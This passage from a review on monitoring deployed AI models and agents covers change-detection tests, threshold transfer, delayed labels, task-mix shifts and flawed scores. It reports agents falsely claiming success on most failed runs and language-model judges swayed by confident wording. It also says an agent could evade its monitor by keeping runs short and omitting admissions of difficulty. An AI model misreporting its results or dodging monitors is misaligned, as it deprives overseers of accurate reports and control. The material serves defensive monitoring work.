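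Şenol then prevented the collapse by giving the models a correct summary instead of the conversation, and made the questions harder at known points. A CUSUM on 20-turn averages detected 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns for one model and 1 of 18 for another. This monitor was badly set up because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. A later CUSUM on single answers detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes, but for the first model it also gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues. In simulations, monitoring one dialogue gave 80% power only for a drop of about 50 points. Pooling 6 dialogues lowered this to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. An operator with many users should therefore pool their conversations.

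Little evidence exists on Hotelling's test for language models or other generative systems. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) studies an encoder based on image-generation methods and uses T² with CUSUM as a baseline. It sets all the covariances to zero because the window contains too few observations to estimate them, which removes the main advantage of T², its sensitivity to unusual combinations of values.

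Thresholds also don't carry over from one system to another. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled. Dubey moved a monitor to a different language model with the same tasks and tools, and the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it could again separate failed runs from healthy ones fairly well. A monitor therefore needs new reference data after every model upgrade, but a customer may not know that the provider has upgraded the model.

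### Changing environments in reinforcement learning

The developer of an agent that is still learning, unlike the operator of a frozen one, needs to know whether the environment has changed so much that old data would teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for this based on the optimal Q-function. Q(a, s) is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally from then on. The null hypothesis is that this function stays the same throughout the data, and the alternative is that it changes at least once, abruptly or gradually.

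The test works as follows:

1. For each candidate time u, estimate Q once from the data before u and once from the data after it. Leave out candidates near either end, where one of the estimates would rest on too little data.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two estimates for each state and action. Average these differences over the data, or take the largest, with or without dividing by its standard error first.
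3. Multiply the result by √((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀), where the data run from T₀ to T, and keep the highest value over all candidates.
4. Use a bootstrap with random normal noise to find out how high this value would be if Q had not changed.

The weight in the third step is 0.5 for a candidate in the middle and 0.3 for one a tenth of the way in. Li and colleagues' test is applied to a complete dataset and gives one p-value, so it has no average run length. They call their statistics "CUSUM-type", but the test has no running sum that resets at zero.

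Their main example is the Intern Health Study, which sent junior doctors phone messages encouraging them to be active and used their step count as the reward. A message might at first add 500 steps and later, when the doctors are tired of the messages, take away 500. A frozen agent that never sends messages would get the same rewards throughout, so the Mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test would not detect the change. The Q-function test can detect that the value of sending a message has reversed if the data include both actions. The study's data include both because a random draw decided each week whether to send a message. A frozen agent that always takes the same action in a given state produces no data on the other action in that state.

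A frozen agent's average reward falls if more episodes start in difficult states or a software error makes it choose worse actions, even though the optimal Q-function stays the same. An operator would want an alarm in both cases, but this test isn't meant to give one.

In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects, 100 time points and a change halfway, all three versions of the test controlled the false alarm rate and detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. Li and colleagues also had an agent learn only from data after the latest detected change. It earned more reward than an agent that learned from all the data, and at least as much as one that gave more weight to recent data. In the Intern Health Study, the p-values for emergency doctors fell fairly steadily over the range of dates tested, while many of those for paediatrics and family practice were close to 1. These results support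 using the test to choose training data, but they don't show how soon a monitor would detect harm. There is little evidence on that question from changing environments beyond Greenberg and Mannor's simulations.

### Late answers and a changing mix of tasks

Tests that use accuracy need the correct answers, which often arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70 over about a month. A detector raises an alarm when precision drops by more than 5%. If the answers arrive a week late, the alarm comes several steps later, and if they arrive a month late, the simulation ends without an alarm. For mental-health predictions, a delay of a year may be the most realistic.

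A subtler problem arises when some outcomes are known sooner than others. If a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, the hospital learns of a return on the day it happens but must wait the full 30 days to count a patient as not returning. A CUSUM updated as results arrive would therefore include too high a proportion of returns at first and could raise a false alarm. Holding every result back for 30 days solves this but adds 30 days of delay.

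Some operators monitor the model's inputs while they wait. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that ran CUSUM on a measure of distance between old and new audio recordings in two COVID-19 datasets. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and testing many inputs produces many false alarms. In the classifier simulation, monitors that tested 22 features at each step raised alerts even before the drift began, and the alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) found that false alarms accumulated in the same way with five common detectors of this kind, and that a Bonferroni correction often reduced their power.

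A change in the mix of tasks can look exactly like deterioration. Suppose an agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If two-thirds of its tasks are easy, its pass rate is 80%. If the share of easy tasks falls to five-ninths, its pass rate drops to 75%, although the agent is as good as ever. A larger share of easy tasks is more dangerous, because it can hide a real decline. Steiner's chart can correct for the mix by comparing each result with the probability for that case, so a failure by the agent would count for more on an easy task than on a hard one. This works only if the operator can judge difficulty in advance, and it doesn't help with kinds of task that are missing from the reference data. A fixed benchmark keeps the mix constant, but it won't reveal a fault that affects only tasks outside the benchmark.

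### Interventions and flawed scores

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 patients then develop sepsis instead of 40. A calibration monitor would indicate that the model overestimates risk, even though its predictions would have been accurate without the treatment. Retraining on these results would make matters worse, because the new model would predict a lower risk for similar patients, and doctors might stop treating them.

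The operator can avoid part of this problem by taking the reference data from a period when doctors were already using the model. The effect of treatment is then part of normal performance, but the monitor will react if doctors start to treat more or fewer of the flagged patients. Comparing against untreated patients would remove the effect of treatment, but withholding treatment for monitoring is often unethical.

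The same thing happens when a monitor's alarm brings in a helper. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model stepped in after an alarm and recovered 23 of 70 failed tasks. If such a helper always rescues a third of failures, a fall in the original agent's pass rate from 80% to 75% lowers the whole system's pass rate only from 86.7% to 83.3%. The operator should therefore also record how often the helper steps in, or how the agent would have done alone.

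Sometimes the score is wrong. Kumar and colleagues' agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs. An operator who relied on such claims would see a pass rate of 98% when the true rate was 80%, and 97.5% when it was 75%. The Mean test would need over 5,000 tasks to detect that half-point fall, compared with 420 to detect the true five-point fall. If false claims became more common as the agent got worse, even 5,000 tasks might not be enough.

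A second language model isn't a reliable judge of whether an agent has succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false claims of success in 9,876 agent runs on a customer-service benchmark and 1,879 runs on a coding benchmark. Given one false success and one other run, the best judge on the first benchmark picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to rate runs as successful when they ended with confident wording. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, at 83%.

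Other substitutes can move in the wrong direction. In Şenol's dialogues, one model's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a CUSUM for falling similarity would have stayed at zero. The model had settled on a wrong account of the state and kept reasoning from it.

Checking the result directly with a program, where possible, is usually better than any statistical test of behaviour. Dubey wrote checks that recompute the total an agent reports and confirm that it made all the required calls. Together, the checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the behavioural monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 later tasks, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Such checks exist only for tasks with a clear right answer, and they can't detect whether the agent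 did something harmful along the way.

An agent may also learn to avoid setting off the monitor. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could easily evade theirs by keeping its runs short and leaving out phrases that admit difficulty, and they advise never training an agent against its own monitor. Such training could easily make failures harder to detect without reducing their number. A random sample checked by hand is harder to game, and it need not be large. In their experiment, 64 of the agent's 331 claims of success were false, so a random check of 20 claims would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one false claim.
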